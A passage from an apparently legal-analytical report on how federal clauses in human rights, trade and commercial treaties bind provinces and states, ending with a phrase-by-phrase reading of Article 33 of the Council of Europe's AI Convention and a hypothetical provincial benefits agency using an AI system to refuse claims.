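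Canada answered in February 2000 that education was exclusively a provincial matter and that Ontario had no plans to extend the funding. In 2001 Ontario introduced a partial tax credit for private school fees, but the next provincial government abolished it in 2003. The Committee raised the subject again when it reviewed Canada in 2005, but Ontario still funds Catholic schools and not Jewish ones.

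### Power and will

The Committee held the country responsible each time, and no defence based on federalism succeeded. What happened to the laws varied a great deal.

Australia's national parliament could legislate to carry out the Covenant, and the government at the time agreed with the complaint. Canada's parliament could not simply pass a law on how Ontario funds its schools, because the provinces have power over education. This limit on federal power did not matter in Quebec, because the province chose to act.

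Ottawa's lack of power only partly explains Waldman, though. Ontario could have funded other religious schools by ordinary legislation, and Ottawa could have offered money towards the cost. Ontario and the national parliament could also have acted together to end the Catholic schools' constitutional protection, as Quebec and Newfoundland had each done with parliament to remove similar guarantees in the late 1990s. Either step would have been expensive or unpopular, and neither government wanted to take it.

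Australia also shows that a national government may have the power to override local laws but not want to use it. In 2000 Western Australia and the Northern Territory had laws requiring prison terms for some property offences, including offences by children. The Committee questioned whether these laws complied with the Covenant, and warned that political arrangements between the national government and the states or territories could not excuse restrictions that the Covenant forbids. John Howard's government declined to override the laws and instead made a deal with the Northern Territory to pay for programmes to keep young offenders out of court. The territory repealed its law in 2001, after an election brought in a new government, but Western Australia kept its law.

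Judging by these cases, if a benefits agency refuses a claimant an appeal, as in the earlier example, an international body may well find that the country broke its promise. But whether the agency starts hearing appeals will depend on who governs the province, who governs the country, and what the national government is able and willing to do.

### Argentina's federal defence

The American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty of the Organization of American States, has a federal clause, Article 28, of the kind the Covenant's drafters rejected. The United States proposed the clause and signed the treaty in 1977, but never ratified it. The national government must carry out the provisions within its own legislative and judicial jurisdiction. On matters under the constituent units' jurisdiction, it must "immediately take suitable measures" so that their authorities can adopt what the Convention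 requires. This obligation goes further than a duty to recommend and looks more like a reasonable-measures clause.

Argentina tried to rely on its federal structure in *Garrido and Baigorria v. Argentina*. Police in the province of Mendoza detained Adolfo Garrido and Raúl Baigorria in April 1990, and their families never saw them again. Argentina accepted responsibility before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases under the Convention, but then argued that the province should provide reparations, as it had made its own agreement with the families.

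The Court rejected this in 1998 on two grounds. Argentina had behaved since it ratified the Convention as though the national government had jurisdiction over human rights, so it could not claim the opposite. The Court added that tribunals had held for more than a century that a country could not use its federal structure to avoid an international obligation. It cited, among other authorities, an 1875 arbitration over the *Montijo*, an American steamship seized by rebels in Panama, then a state of Colombia.

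The first ground leaves open whether Article 28 would help a federation that had consistently treated human rights as a provincial matter since joining. Under the second ground, it probably would not. The Court took the same line the following year in an advisory opinion on foreigners facing execution in the United States, holding that human rights treaties bind the countries that join them, whether federal or unitary.

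The families won their case, and the Court ordered Argentina to pay compensation, search for the two men's remains, and investigate and punish those responsible. Nine years later, in a 2007 order on compliance, the Court found that Argentina had still not finished the investigation or the search.

### The American federalism understandings

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 and two other human rights treaties, on torture and on racial discrimination, in 1994. It attached a federalism understanding to each, in almost the same words. The Covenant's understanding has a further sentence, closely following Article 28 of the American Convention, that has the federal government take measures appropriate to the federal system so that state and local authorities may fulfil the treaty. The United States had failed to get a federal clause into the Covenant, and this understanding put a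 version of one into its own ratification.

American lawyers disagree about what this achieved. Emery writes in *Treaty Solutions from the Land Down Under* that by leaving the choice to the states, the federal government "seems to have waived responsibility" for those duties and may be violating international law. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of American foreign relations law, thought the understandings served no legal purpose, because the federal government has jurisdiction over everything that arises under a treaty. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith defended them as valid. Emery adds that the states gained little from the practice, since the federal government can leave the understanding off the next treaty.

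The waiver reading is hard to reconcile with how the government explained the text. In 1992 the administration told the Senate that it was not proposing a reservation to Article 50, since it did not intend to modify or limit U.S. obligations. It wanted to notify other parties of how a federal system would carry out the Covenant. If a statement's purpose decides whether it is a reservation, this one left the United States responsible for compliance in every state. The declaration that the treaty was not self-executing probably mattered more to people in the states, because it kept them from relying on the Covenant in court.

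Other governments' objections to the American ratification of the Covenant mostly concerned matters other than federalism. Eleven European countries objected, chiefly to reservations that preserved the death penalty for crimes committed by children and narrowed the ban on cruel treatment. The Netherlands added that, in its view, the American understandings and declarations did not affect the obligations of the United States.

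The Human Rights Committee reached a similar view when it first reviewed the United States in 1995. It welcomed the government's assurance that the federalism understanding was not a reservation. But it expected the Covenant to be applied unevenly, because the states had wide control over criminal and family law and the federal and state governments had no formal mechanism for making sure that states applied it.

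The State Department writes the national report to the Committee and decides how much to include about the states, which do not report themselves. Its 2007 report on racial discrimination had an annex on civil rights programmes in four states. In 2010 Harold Koh, the department's chief lawyer, wrote to state governors about the treaties and the reports. His letters invited them to share information but did not require them to respond. The next report on the Covenant had an annex on state, local and tribal human rights bodies.

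Some local governments have gone further than US treaty obligations require. San Francisco passed an ordinance in 1998 based on the UN convention on discrimination against women, which the United States has never ratified. But for more than a decade after the United States joined the Covenant, states kept sentencing people to death for crimes committed at 16 or 17, as the American reservation allowed. The Supreme Court ended this in 2005 under the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments, citing the Covenant only as evidence of world opinion.

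The Committee reviewed the United States again in October 2023. Many of its concerns were about state laws, including the abortion restrictions that many states had adopted or begun to enforce after the Supreme Court ended the federal constitutional right in 2022. It addressed its recommendations on these laws to the United States as a whole, as Article 50 requires, and again asked for an independent national human rights institution, which the country still lacked. The federal government's willingness to take part in such reviews can also change. In November 2025 it sent no delegation to its Universal Periodic Review, a separate process in which governments on the UN Human Rights Council examine each other's records.

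## The record in trade and commercial treaties

Commercial treaties have mostly ended up covering states and provinces, even on subjects that a country's constitution left to them. Some took decades to do so, and national governments have sometimes had to pay when a state or province broke the rules.

### Sales contracts, one province at a time

The UN sales convention supplies default rules for contracts between businesses in different countries, such as when a contract exists and what a buyer can claim for faulty goods. In Canada, contract law belongs mostly to the provinces. When Canada acceded in April 1991, it used the convention's territorial-unit clause to extend it to eight of its ten provinces and the Northwest Territories, according to UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. The convention took effect in those places on 1 May 1992.

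Canada extended the United Nations convention to Quebec and Saskatchewan by a declaration in April 1992. The Dutch government's entry on the convention gives 1 November 1992 as the date it took effect in both. The Yukon followed at the start of 1993, and Nunavut, created in 1999, on 1 January 2004. Pace Law School in New York lists all ten provinces and all three territories as covered. Covering all the provinces took about eighteen months from accession.

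Each addition required action by two governments. The act published by the Government of Yukon required the territory's minister to ask the federal government for the declaration. The convention would then apply from the first day of the month after six months had passed since the UN received the declaration. This method also let one province have different terms temporarily. Canada declared that, for British Columbia only, it would not apply a rule that extends the convention to some contracts with businesses in countries that had not joined it. Canada withdrew that declaration on 31 July 1992, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

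The United States ratified the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods in 1986 without excluding any state. American courts treat the convention as self-executing, so on 1 January 1988 it replaced state sales law for the contracts it covers in all fifty states, and no state legislature had to act.

Joining cost a province little. The convention leaves domestic sales alone, and two businesses can agree to exclude it from their contract.

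### Arbitration awards

The New York Convention has a limiting clause but does not let a country list the provinces it covers. The United States took twelve years to join. Its delegates to the 1958 conference had advised against signing, partly because they expected the convention to conflict with state law or, if the government avoided the conflict, to bring no real advantage. Congress passed a single statute for the whole country in July 1970, and the convention took effect in the United States on 29 December. A defendant sued in a state court over an arbitration award can have the case moved to a federal court.

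The convention therefore applied throughout the United States from the first day, although its effect on insurance has long been disputed. Some states forbid arbitration clauses in insurance policies, and a federal statute keeps Congress from overriding state insurance law by accident. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the convention overrides those state bans.

Canada joined in May 1986, and the convention took effect there that August. British Columbia had passed its implementing statute the year before. The national parliament passed legislation for federal matters, and the provinces and territories did the same for matters under their control, so a company can now enforce a foreign arbitration award anywhere in Canada.

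The provincial laws still differ. Ontario repealed its act on the convention in 1988 and relied on a UN model law with very similar enforcement rules until a 2017 act restored the convention's text. In 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to let Yugraneft, a Russian company, enforce an award in Alberta because the company had missed the province's two-year limit. The court rejected an argument that the longest limit anywhere in Canada should apply.

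### Canada's liquor boards

Sales and arbitration law mainly concern private businesses. Trade agreements restrain governments, so a province or state has more reason to resist them.

Each Canadian province has a liquor board that controls the sale of alcohol. In the 1980s many boards charged higher mark-ups on imported drinks than on Canadian ones, stocked fewer of them, and kept them out of some shops. The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, complained under GATT, and Canada relied on GATT's reasonable-measures clause, Article XXIV:12.

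The panel report that GATT published in 1988 sets out both sides' arguments. Canada said that a provincial practice was not a breach unless Ottawa had failed to make reasonable efforts. The Europeans said that GATT's rules applied to the provinces in full, and that the clause only limited Ottawa's duty to enforce them. The drafting history gave Canada some support. Negotiators had weakened a 1946 text requiring "all measures open to" a government. At the Havana trade conference of 1947–48, delegates twice proposed and then withdrew a sentence making each member responsible for its regional governments' conduct.

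Canada and the Europeans also disagreed about which measures were reasonable. Canada wanted to count only steps that fitted the normal politics of a federation, which ruled out anything exceptional, such as federal legislation on a matter traditionally left to the provinces. The Europeans suggested a federal statute or a court challenge to the provincial rules. They also suggested that Ottawa cut federal customs duties on imported drinks, which would have offset part of the mark-ups without any province's consent.

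The panel did not say which of these steps Canada had to take. It accepted that a government is the final judge of whether it can take a particular measure. But Canada had to show the other members that it had taken every reasonable measure available, and they would decide whether it had met its obligations. Canada failed to show this. Since 1979 Ottawa had been pressing the boards to honour a non-binding statement of intentions that the provinces had written. On wine, the statement promised only not to widen the existing gap in mark-ups. The panel concluded that Ottawa had been enforcing its own reading of GATT, and asked Canada to report on further steps before the end of 1988.

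The United States then brought a complaint about beer. The same panel members heard the case, and their report, GATT (1991), settled the main disagreement in the Europeans' favour. Article XXIV:12 only qualified the national government's duty to implement the other rules and was not an exception to them, so they still applied to provincial measures.

Canada now had to show "a serious, persistent and convincing effort" to make the boards comply. The panel found that it had made no such effort on the restrictions that kept imported beer out of some shops, which the 1988 panel had already condemned, or on the extra mark-ups. It gave Ottawa time to act on provincial bans on private delivery of imported beer, which nobody had raised in 1988. According to the WTO's *Canada* entry on the case, Canada had until the end of March 1992 to report on the old complaints and until the end of July to report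 on the new ones.

Under this test, a national government that has just learned of a breach can comply by starting to act, but after a ruling it must show much more. The panel still did not order Ottawa to pass a law. In July 1992 the United States put a 50 per cent duty on beer from Ontario alone, Canada retaliated, and the two governments settled the following year.

### Beer laws in the American states

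Canada had meanwhile brought its own case against American beer and wine laws, and the panel decided it in 1992. It found that 28 states required imports to go through a wholesaler but let local producers sell without one. Other states gave tax breaks to local breweries, and Mississippi taxed wine less if it was made from a grape variety that grows only in a limited area. The panel upheld nine states' restrictions on stronger beer because they treated foreign and American beer alike.

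The United States invoked Article XXIV:12 to defend any state law that the GATT panel might fault. The panel noted that the United States had offered no evidence that it lacked the means to make the states comply. It held that the clause covers only regional measures that the national government cannot control under the constitution. A wider reading would give federations a privilege that unitary countries lacked. Kierstead read the clause's history similarly. GATT was part of US federal law and took precedence over conflicting state law, so the American defence failed.

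The panel's reading makes the clause work rather like a limiting clause, so it could help Canada far more than Australia.

Washington could override the states, but it did not necessarily do so. According to the *United States* entry of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the case was still at the implementation stage in late 1994. When Congress approved the agreements that created the WTO that year, it provided that only the federal government may ask a court to strike down a state law for conflicting with them. A Canadian brewer shut out of a state's market therefore could not sue the state on that ground.

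### Full responsibility after 1994

The new agreements also dealt with Article XXIV:12, in the WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXIV*. Each member is "fully responsible" for the observance of GATT and must still take reasonable measures to make its regional governments comply. If it cannot secure compliance after a ruling, the complaining country can seek compensation or suspend trade concessions. Governments thus accepted in 1994 much the same idea that delegates had twice withdrawn at Havana.

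Under the Understanding, a country can meet its obligation to take reasonable measures and still face trade retaliation. Suppose Ottawa has argued with a province, offered it money and gone to court, all without success. It has met its obligation, but Canadian exporters may still face higher tariffs abroad until the province changes its practice.

State laws came before the WTO again in the Gambling case. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with an online betting industry, complained in 2003 that American laws shut its companies out. The panel faulted three federal laws and the laws of four states: Louisiana, Massachusetts, South Dakota and Utah. In 2005 the Appellate Body, which then heard WTO appeals, reversed the findings on the state laws. It held that the panel should not have examined any of the eight state laws before it, because Antigua had not made an initial case against them.

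The American trade office, USTR, announced that the gambling dispute with Antigua had ended "with no adverse finding against any state law". This was because Antigua had pleaded its case against the state laws weakly. The Appellate Body did not hold that state laws were exempt or that the bans were lawful. It still faulted three federal laws, because the United States had not shown that its restrictions also applied to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. Two of the three, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act, rely partly on state law to define the gambling they punish.

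### Lists of who must buy openly

Governments were more cautious about opening their own purchasing to foreign companies. The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement forbids discrimination against foreign bidders, but only by the public bodies each party lists, and only for contracts above certain values. According to the Congressional Research Service's *WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)*, the American list covers 85 federal bodies and voluntary commitments by 37 states. Thirteen states, including Ohio, New Jersey and Virginia, are not on the list. Several listed states kept exceptions for goods such as steel and cars.

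Canada's provinces stayed out of the WTO Government Procurement Agreement for years, and in return the United States denied Canadian companies access to purchasing by the states listed in it. A 2009 American stimulus law required many public works to use American iron and steel. Canada wanted an exemption, and in February 2010 the two countries agreed to open provincial and state purchasing to each other's companies. The provinces then joined the WTO agreement through its revised version, which took effect on 6 April 2014, according to the USTR's *WTO Government Procurement Agreement* page.

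Massachusetts was on the list of states covered by the procurement agreement, but in 1996 it passed a law penalising companies that did business in Burma. The state added 10 per cent to such companies' bids when it compared prices. Khan discusses the law as a test of how far a state may go in foreign affairs. The European Union and Japan complained to the WTO, then suspended the case while American businesses sued in the United States. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck the law down because it conflicted with federal sanctions on Burma, without relying on the procurement agreement.

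The American list also shrank in later agreements. *Government Procurement Agreements Contain Similar Provisions, but Market Access Commitments Vary* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, compares several agreements and finds that their rules were much the same but the purchasing they opened varied. The United States opened no state purchasing under the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which it signed in 2016 and left in 2017.

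The European Union wanted the provinces committed before talks began on CETA, its trade agreement with Canada. Paquin (2025), in *The Growing Influence of Provinces in Canada's Trade Negotiations*, reproduces a February 2009 letter in which Canada's trade minister explained to Quebec's premier that many European interests lay in provincial areas such as services and public purchasing. The minister promised that provincial officials would join the Canadian delegation for talks on provincial matters, and said he expected them to have authority to make binding commitments on those matters.

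Canada's provinces helped write the negotiating mandate for CETA, saw the draft texts and attended more than 275 meetings. They could not speak in the formal sessions, but they could pass notes and ask for a pause. Quebec alone submitted more than 150 position papers. CETA's purchasing rules, which have applied since 2017, cover provinces, municipalities and hospitals. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada-EU Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* points out that provinces and municipalities spend far more on purchases than the federal government does. CETA also drops GATT's qualified language and requires each side to ensure that all levels of government comply.

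If a listed province bought an AI system to decide benefit claims, the procurement rules would require it to let foreign companies bid fairly for the contract, but they would not help a claimant whose claim the system refused.

### When the country pays for its province

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994 to 2020, let an investor from one member country claim damages from another member's national government before a panel of arbitrators, even if a province, state or town had caused the loss.

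Metalclad, a Californian waste company, built a hazardous-waste landfill in Guadalcázar, a municipality in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí. Federal officials had assured the company that it had the permits it needed. In December 1995 the municipality refused a construction permit for the finished site, and in September 1997 the state governor declared the area a nature reserve to protect rare cacti. When Metalclad brought a claim under NAFTA, Mexico did not argue that the acts of a town or state fell outside the treaty. In August 2000 the tribunal awarded Metalclad US$16,685,000. A court in British Columbia, where the arbitration had its legal seat, set aside part of the reasoning but let most of the award stand because of the governor's decree. Mexico paid about US$16 million in 2001.

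AbitibiBowater, a paper company based in Montreal but incorporated in the United States, announced in December 2008 that it would close its last mill in Newfoundland and Labrador. Within weeks the province's legislature took over the company's timber and water rights and its hydroelectric assets. The company claimed about C$500 million from Canada, and the national government settled for C$130 million in August 2010. Prime Minister Stephen Harper said that Ottawa would not ask the province for the money, but that he wanted provinces to bear such costs in future.

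The province kept the assets and taxpayers across Canada paid, so the settlement gave other provinces little reason to be careful. Harper's warning didn't prevent the next large claim. In February 2011 Ontario halted offshore wind projects, and in 2016 a tribunal ordered Canada to pay about C$25 million, plus some legal costs, to Windstream Energy, an American-owned developer. A payment compensates the investor and satisfies the country's obligation, but the law that caused the loss can stay in place.

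### Why these treaties reached the provinces and states

Four features of commercial treaties help to explain their reach, though none of them was enough by itself.

Reciprocal benefit is the most obvious reason for a state or province to accept a treaty's commitments. A province that stayed out of the sales convention also left its exporters out, and an American list that excluded Canadian companies gave the provinces a reason to open their purchasing. But a company in Ohio can bid for foreign public contracts under the WTO agreement even though the agreement does not open Ohio's own purchasing to foreign bidders, so Ohio has little to gain by joining. Reciprocity persuades a state or province only if other countries can withhold the benefit from it specifically.

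Reciprocity can also work against compliance. After the United States raised tariffs on Canada in 2025, liquor boards in Ontario and Quebec took American alcohol off their shelves. Paquin calls this a direct violation of the agreement that replaced NAFTA. The provinces knew the rules well and broke them to pressure Washington.

Model statutes made treaties easier to join by saving drafting time, but a treaty still needed supporters willing to find time for it in a legislature. The Uniform Law Conference, which drafts model acts for Canadian provinces, had one for the sales convention by 1985 that legislatures could copy with few changes. In Australia, uniform laws for the New York Convention stalled in several states. The 1973 convention on international wills includes a uniform law as an annex. A number of American states have enacted that law and the Senate approved the convention in 1991,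 but the United States has never ratified it.

Remedies mattered in the beer cases, where a ruling let the complaining country raise duties on the other's exports. But the sales convention covers every province even though it has no body that can rule against a country. Courts apply its rules in contract disputes between businesses. Even a country that wins a trade case may gain little from a remedy. After Antigua won against the United States, the WTO let it suspend US$21 million a year in American intellectual property rights, a tiny sum for the United States. In January 2025 the Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that hope of a settlement was fading.

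Negotiated lists bring in states and provinces that would resist a general rule, but they also let thirteen American states stay out. The GATT rules on beer, by contrast, applied to states that had never agreed to them. Covering provincial purchasing also did not require the close provincial involvement seen in CETA, which Kukucha (2016), in *Provincial/Territorial Governments and the Negotiation of International Trade Agreements*, doubted Canada would repeat. In the talks for the Trans-Pacific agreement that eleven countries signed in 2018, the provinces got briefings, often late and very long, that one Ontario official called a "data dump". The agreement still covers provincial purchasing.

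A commitment to hear appeals against AI decisions would have few of these advantages. Foreign governments would have no matching benefit to withhold from a province that refused, and no exporter would lose sales. Legislatures could still copy a model statute on appeals as easily as one on sales contracts. Listing provinces individually would let willing ones accept the duty early, but it would not cover claimants in the others.

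## The federal clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention

Among existing treaties, the Council of Europe's AI Convention comes closest to the hypothetical commitment on contesting AI decisions. It has no court. Its federal clause, Article 33, lets a federation limit its duties on matters that belong to its constituent units, but the federation has to claim that limit, and none had done so by October 2026.

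### What the convention requires of governments

The convention's firmest duty, in Article 3, concerns AI used by public authorities or on their behalf. The Council of Europe's explanatory report records the drafters' shared understanding that public authorities are public bodies at any level, including provincial and municipal ones. It also gives distributing welfare benefits as an example of a use that could harm human rights. The convention therefore covers a provincial benefits agency's use of AI unless a reservation changes that.

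For other private companies, a party only has to "address risks and impacts". It must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, Thouvenin (2026) concluded that Switzerland has to legislate for private actors in only a few situations, probably those involving equal pay and the influence of media companies and large online platforms on democracy.

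Article 3 also excludes national defence and lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, though the convention still covers ordinary police work. These exclusions mostly remove work that central governments do. Schools, hospitals, local policing and welfare, which states or provinces run in many federations, therefore make up a larger share of what the convention covers.

Five articles matter most to someone who has lost a benefit because of an AI system:

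- Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk. In sensitive fields, the drafters thought, a list of the factors that the system takes into account could be enough.
- Article 14 contains the duties on contesting decisions and lodging complaints.
- Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees, under existing law, where a system significantly affects human rights. The drafters' example was review by a human, before or after the decision.
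- Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, with documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use.
- Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate independent bodies that oversee compliance and have the powers, expertise and resources to do it. Existing data protection authorities or human rights commissions can take on the job.

The convention's drafters left each country to judge whether a system's effect on human rights is "significant" and to define when a system has "substantially informed" a decision. They also wrote that administrative measures can satisfy any duty in the convention to adopt "measures". In a federation, a province may therefore not need a new statute. For example, its benefits agency could start hearing appeals on a minister's instruction.

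Article 14's general duty to provide remedies applies only where this is "consistent with" a party's domestic legal system. A federation might argue that its legal system includes its division of powers, so a national government that cannot legislate on provincial appeals has no duty to provide remedies there. But the drafters wrote, in their comments on Article 4, that the convention's references to domestic law do not exempt a party from its international obligations. Article 33 would also have little purpose if every federation already had this excuse.

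### Article 33, phrase by phrase

Under the first paragraph, "a federal State may reserve the right" to take on the convention's obligations in a way that fits its division of powers. The clause is optional, and a federation that makes no reservation has the same duties as a unitary country, in every province. The word "State" appears to exclude the European Union, since Article 32, on territory, names the Union alongside states and Articles 33 and 34 do not.

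The reservation can extend to all "obligations under this Convention", whereas a reservation under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can affect only one chapter. Article 34 requires only a written notification that the country "avails itself" of the reservation, so a federation doesn't have to list the duties or provinces concerned. Other governments would learn that a federation had limited its duties, but not how far.

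The limit must be consistent with the federation's "fundamental principles governing the relationship" between its central government and its units. The drafters explained in the explanatory report that variations in coverage must rest on the constitution or on "other fundamental principles and practices" about the division of powers. A recent policy of leaving AI to the provinces would hardly qualify. Because the drafters included "practices", a long-settled habit of leaving welfare to the provinces might qualify, even where the national parliament has the power to step in. But the word is not in the article itself, so a government relying on it would have a weaker argument than one relying on its constitution.

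The paragraph ends with a proviso that the convention "shall apply to the central government". On a narrow reading, this covers only the AI systems that central departments use, such as those of a national tax office. On a wider reading, it also covers the central government as a lawmaker, so a national parliament with power over private insurers would still have to address the risks of the insurers' AI systems.

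The wider reading fits the rest of the paragraph better, since a division of powers doesn't stop a parliament from using powers it already has. But a government that wanted to do little could point to the New York Convention on arbitration, whose limiting clause expressly imposes full duties on a national government for everything within its legislative power. Article 33 has no such sentence.

The second paragraph covers provisions that fall under the units' jurisdiction. The federal government "shall inform the competent authorities" of them "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to take appropriate action. Unlike the New York Convention, Article 33 sets no deadline for this and gives other parties no right to ask what provincial law provides, but it adds the duty to encourage. A federal government that sent its provinces a favourable opinion and then pressed them not to legislate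 would breach that duty.

The duty to encourage action covers only units that the constitution does not oblige "to take legislative measures", and Swiss cantons may fall outside it. In its legal analysis *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), Switzerland's federal justice office, the Bundesamt für Justiz, noted that the Swiss constitution tells both the national government and the cantons to respect international law. If Switzerland ratified the convention, the office wrote, whichever level already has power over a subject would have to implement the provisions on it. If that includes passing laws, the cantons would have to act even without encouragement.

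### Whether a federation must inform its units without a reservation

Paragraph 2 does not refer to the reservation, and it uses "shall". Read on its own, it obliges every federation that joins to inform and encourage its units. The argument against this reading is that a federation without a reservation already owes full performance everywhere, so a duty to inform and encourage looks pointless unless it replaces another duty. The drafters' comments, which introduce paragraph 2 with the words "In addition" after three paragraphs about the reservation, don't settle the matter.

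The literal reading is still the better one, and it adds very little work for a federation, because a national government that has to secure compliance in its provinces must tell them what the convention requires anyway.

Paragraph 2 limits a federation's duties on provincial matters to information and encouragement only if the federation has made the reservation in paragraph 1. Treating this limit as automatic would be a more serious mistake, because no federation would then need the reservation and the deadline for making it would have no purpose. The precedents the drafters cited make this mistake easier. Apart from the Budapest Convention, all of them (the Refugee Convention, the 1954 convention on stateless persons, the New York Convention and the World Heritage Convention) have limiting clauses that apply automatically.

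### Making the reservation and reviewing it

Article 34 lets a country make the reservation only when it signs or when it deposits its instrument of ratification, acceptance, approval or accession. A federation that has not made the reservation and later finds its provinces unwilling has to persuade them, accept that it is in breach, or leave the convention on about three months' notice. A country that has made the reservation can drop it later, since Article 36 provides for notice of withdrawals.

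Article 34 allows no reservation other than the one in Article 33. If the United States attached a federalism understanding to the convention, as it has to other treaties, and meant it to reduce American duties, Article 34 would permit it only as a notification under Article 33.

Article 32 might give a federation another way to limit its duties. When a country signs or ratifies, it may specify the territories to which the convention applies, and it may add or withdraw territories later. It is unclear whether a federation could name only its willing provinces, as Canada did for the sales convention. The drafters wrote that leaving out part of a country without a valid reason would be incompatible with the convention's purpose, but one valid reason they gave was "different legal systems applying in matters dealt with" in the convention. A federation whose provinces each have their own law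 on welfare appeals could argue that this reason applies to it.

One objection to a federation listing only some of its provinces under Article 32 would be that Article 33 was written for federations and keeps the central government bound throughout the country. A list under Article 32 could free national offices in the provinces left off it. The objection seems strong, but the wording of Article 32 does not rule out such a list, and other parties would have to decide whether to protest.

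The Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives set up by Article 23, is responsible for reviewing reservations. The parties must consult periodically on problems with the convention, including "the effects of any reservation" made under Article 34. The Conference can make nonbinding recommendations on how to interpret the convention, which the drafters expected parties to take into account in good faith. Each party must also report to the Conference on how it applies Article 3, first within two years of joining and then periodically. If two countries disagree about a reservation, under Article 29 they must negotiate or choose another peaceful means of settling the dispute.

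Unlike the UN Human Rights Committee, which consists of independent experts, the Conference will consist of governments, and individuals cannot complain to it. Its members may be reluctant to press a federation that joined on a condition the convention allows. Still, a foreign government could use the Conference to ask a federation which duties it regards as provincial and what its provinces have done since learning of them.

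### The safeguard missing from the AI Convention

Article 33 closely follows Article 41 of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but omits its rule that a reservation may not "exclude or substantially diminish" a federation's duties. In the AI Convention's explanatory report, the drafters expected "some variations in coverage". They did not call these variations minor, as the Budapest drafters had, or explain why they left out the rule.

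Other parties can assess the combined effect of a federation's gaps under the Budapest rule. A federation can comply fully with Article 33, however, even if the convention's standards apply to none of its provincial offices, as long as the central government meets its own duties and encourages the provinces to apply the standards.

How much was lost is debatable. The AI convention's proviso about the central government guarantees something that the Budapest clause does not spell out, because the Budapest proviso protects cooperation between countries. A safeguard against substantial reductions might also have been hard to apply. Other parties can check whether a country has made hacking a crime, but "adequate" transparency and "appropriate" measures give them little to measure a reduction against.

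Governments also had more reason to insist on the safeguard in a cybercrime treaty than in the AI convention. A state with weak hacking laws can shelter people who attack computers abroad, whereas a province that denies appeals mainly harms its own residents. That may explain why other governments would tolerate the gap.

General treaty law offers some protection because it prohibits reservations incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. Governments would find it hard to use this rule against a reservation that the convention expressly permits. They could more easily object that a particular federation had claimed more than its constitution required.

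A federation that doesn't make the reservation therefore gives up a lot. But the drafters said they included Article 33 so that as many countries as possible could join, and a stricter clause might have discouraged some federations from joining.

### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's register entry for the Council of Europe convention listed only one of the five ratifications needed, the European Union's, so the convention was not in force. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, the waiting period in Article 30 would have kept it from entering into force until 1 February 2027.

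Fifteen of the 21 signatories are members of the Council of Europe, including Switzerland, Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Canada and the United States are not, so even if both ratified, three members would still have to ratify before the convention could enter into force.

Some web pages wrongly describe the convention as in force or about to be. In August 2025, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to say that the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The register lists the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and doesn't list France.

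France is missing because the EU has joined on behalf of its members. The member governments reasoned in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the convention overlaps so heavily with EU law that the Union has exclusive power to conclude it, and that "only the Union should become a party". The EU will carry out the convention through its AI Act, which generally applies directly in the member countries, and through other EU laws. A welfare office run by a German Land therefore comes under the same EU rules as a national one, and Germany does not need Article 33.

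That could change if the EU cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member country. In that case, the decision calls for a proposal to let the member countries join alongside the Union. Germany, Austria and Belgium, which are all federations, would then each have to decide about the reservation.

Only three signatories have made declarations, and none concerns federalism. Norway said it would apply the convention's main chapters to private companies. The EU said the same and pointed to its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" for companies and excluded its territory under Russian occupation until it regains control.

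The United States, Canada and Switzerland signed without a recorded reservation under Article 33. That is weak evidence of their plans, because each can still make one when it ratifies. Australia took part in the negotiations as an observer and has not signed. Neither have Argentina and Mexico, two other federations that took part. All three can still sign without an invitation, because Article 30 keeps the convention open to the countries that helped draft it.

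Switzerland has announced the clearest plan. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Swiss communications office OFCOM, a public consultation on the implementing bill will take place in spring 2027. The bill will cover transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

The cantons' share of the work is less clear. The Bundesamt für Justiz left cantonal and municipal law out of its 184-page analysis. It did note that cantonal law mostly governs how cantonal and municipal bodies handle personal data, and that education is largely a cantonal matter. If Switzerland ratifies without the reservation, it will also be responsible under international law for the cantons' AI systems.

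### The benefits agency with and without the reservation

Suppose that the convention is in force for the country, and that caseworkers at the provincial benefits agency nearly always accept an AI system's recommendations. On any sensible definition, the system has "substantially informed" the agency's refusals. Suppose too that the refusals significantly affect a right the country has already promised to protect, such as freedom from discrimination, and that the country's other obligations require a remedy. If the system only sorted the post, or if the dispute involved no human right, Article 14 would not help the claimant, with or without a reservation.

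Article 14 requires measures that make remedies available, so one mishandled appeal might not be a breach, but it would be very hard to defend an agency that offers no appeals in a province with no other body to complain to.

| Situation | No reservation | Reservation under Article 33 |
|---|---|---|
| A national benefits office hears no appeals | Breach | Breach |
| A provincial agency hears no appeals, and only the province can change this | Breach | No breach, if the national government informed and encouraged the province |
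| A provincial agency hears no appeals, and the national parliament could change this | Breach | Probably a breach, unless settled practice leaves benefits to the provinces |
| A provincial agency hears no appeals while running a national benefit under national law | Breach | Very likely a breach |
| The national government never tells the provinces about the convention | Probably a breach of Article 33(2) | Breach of Article 33(2) |

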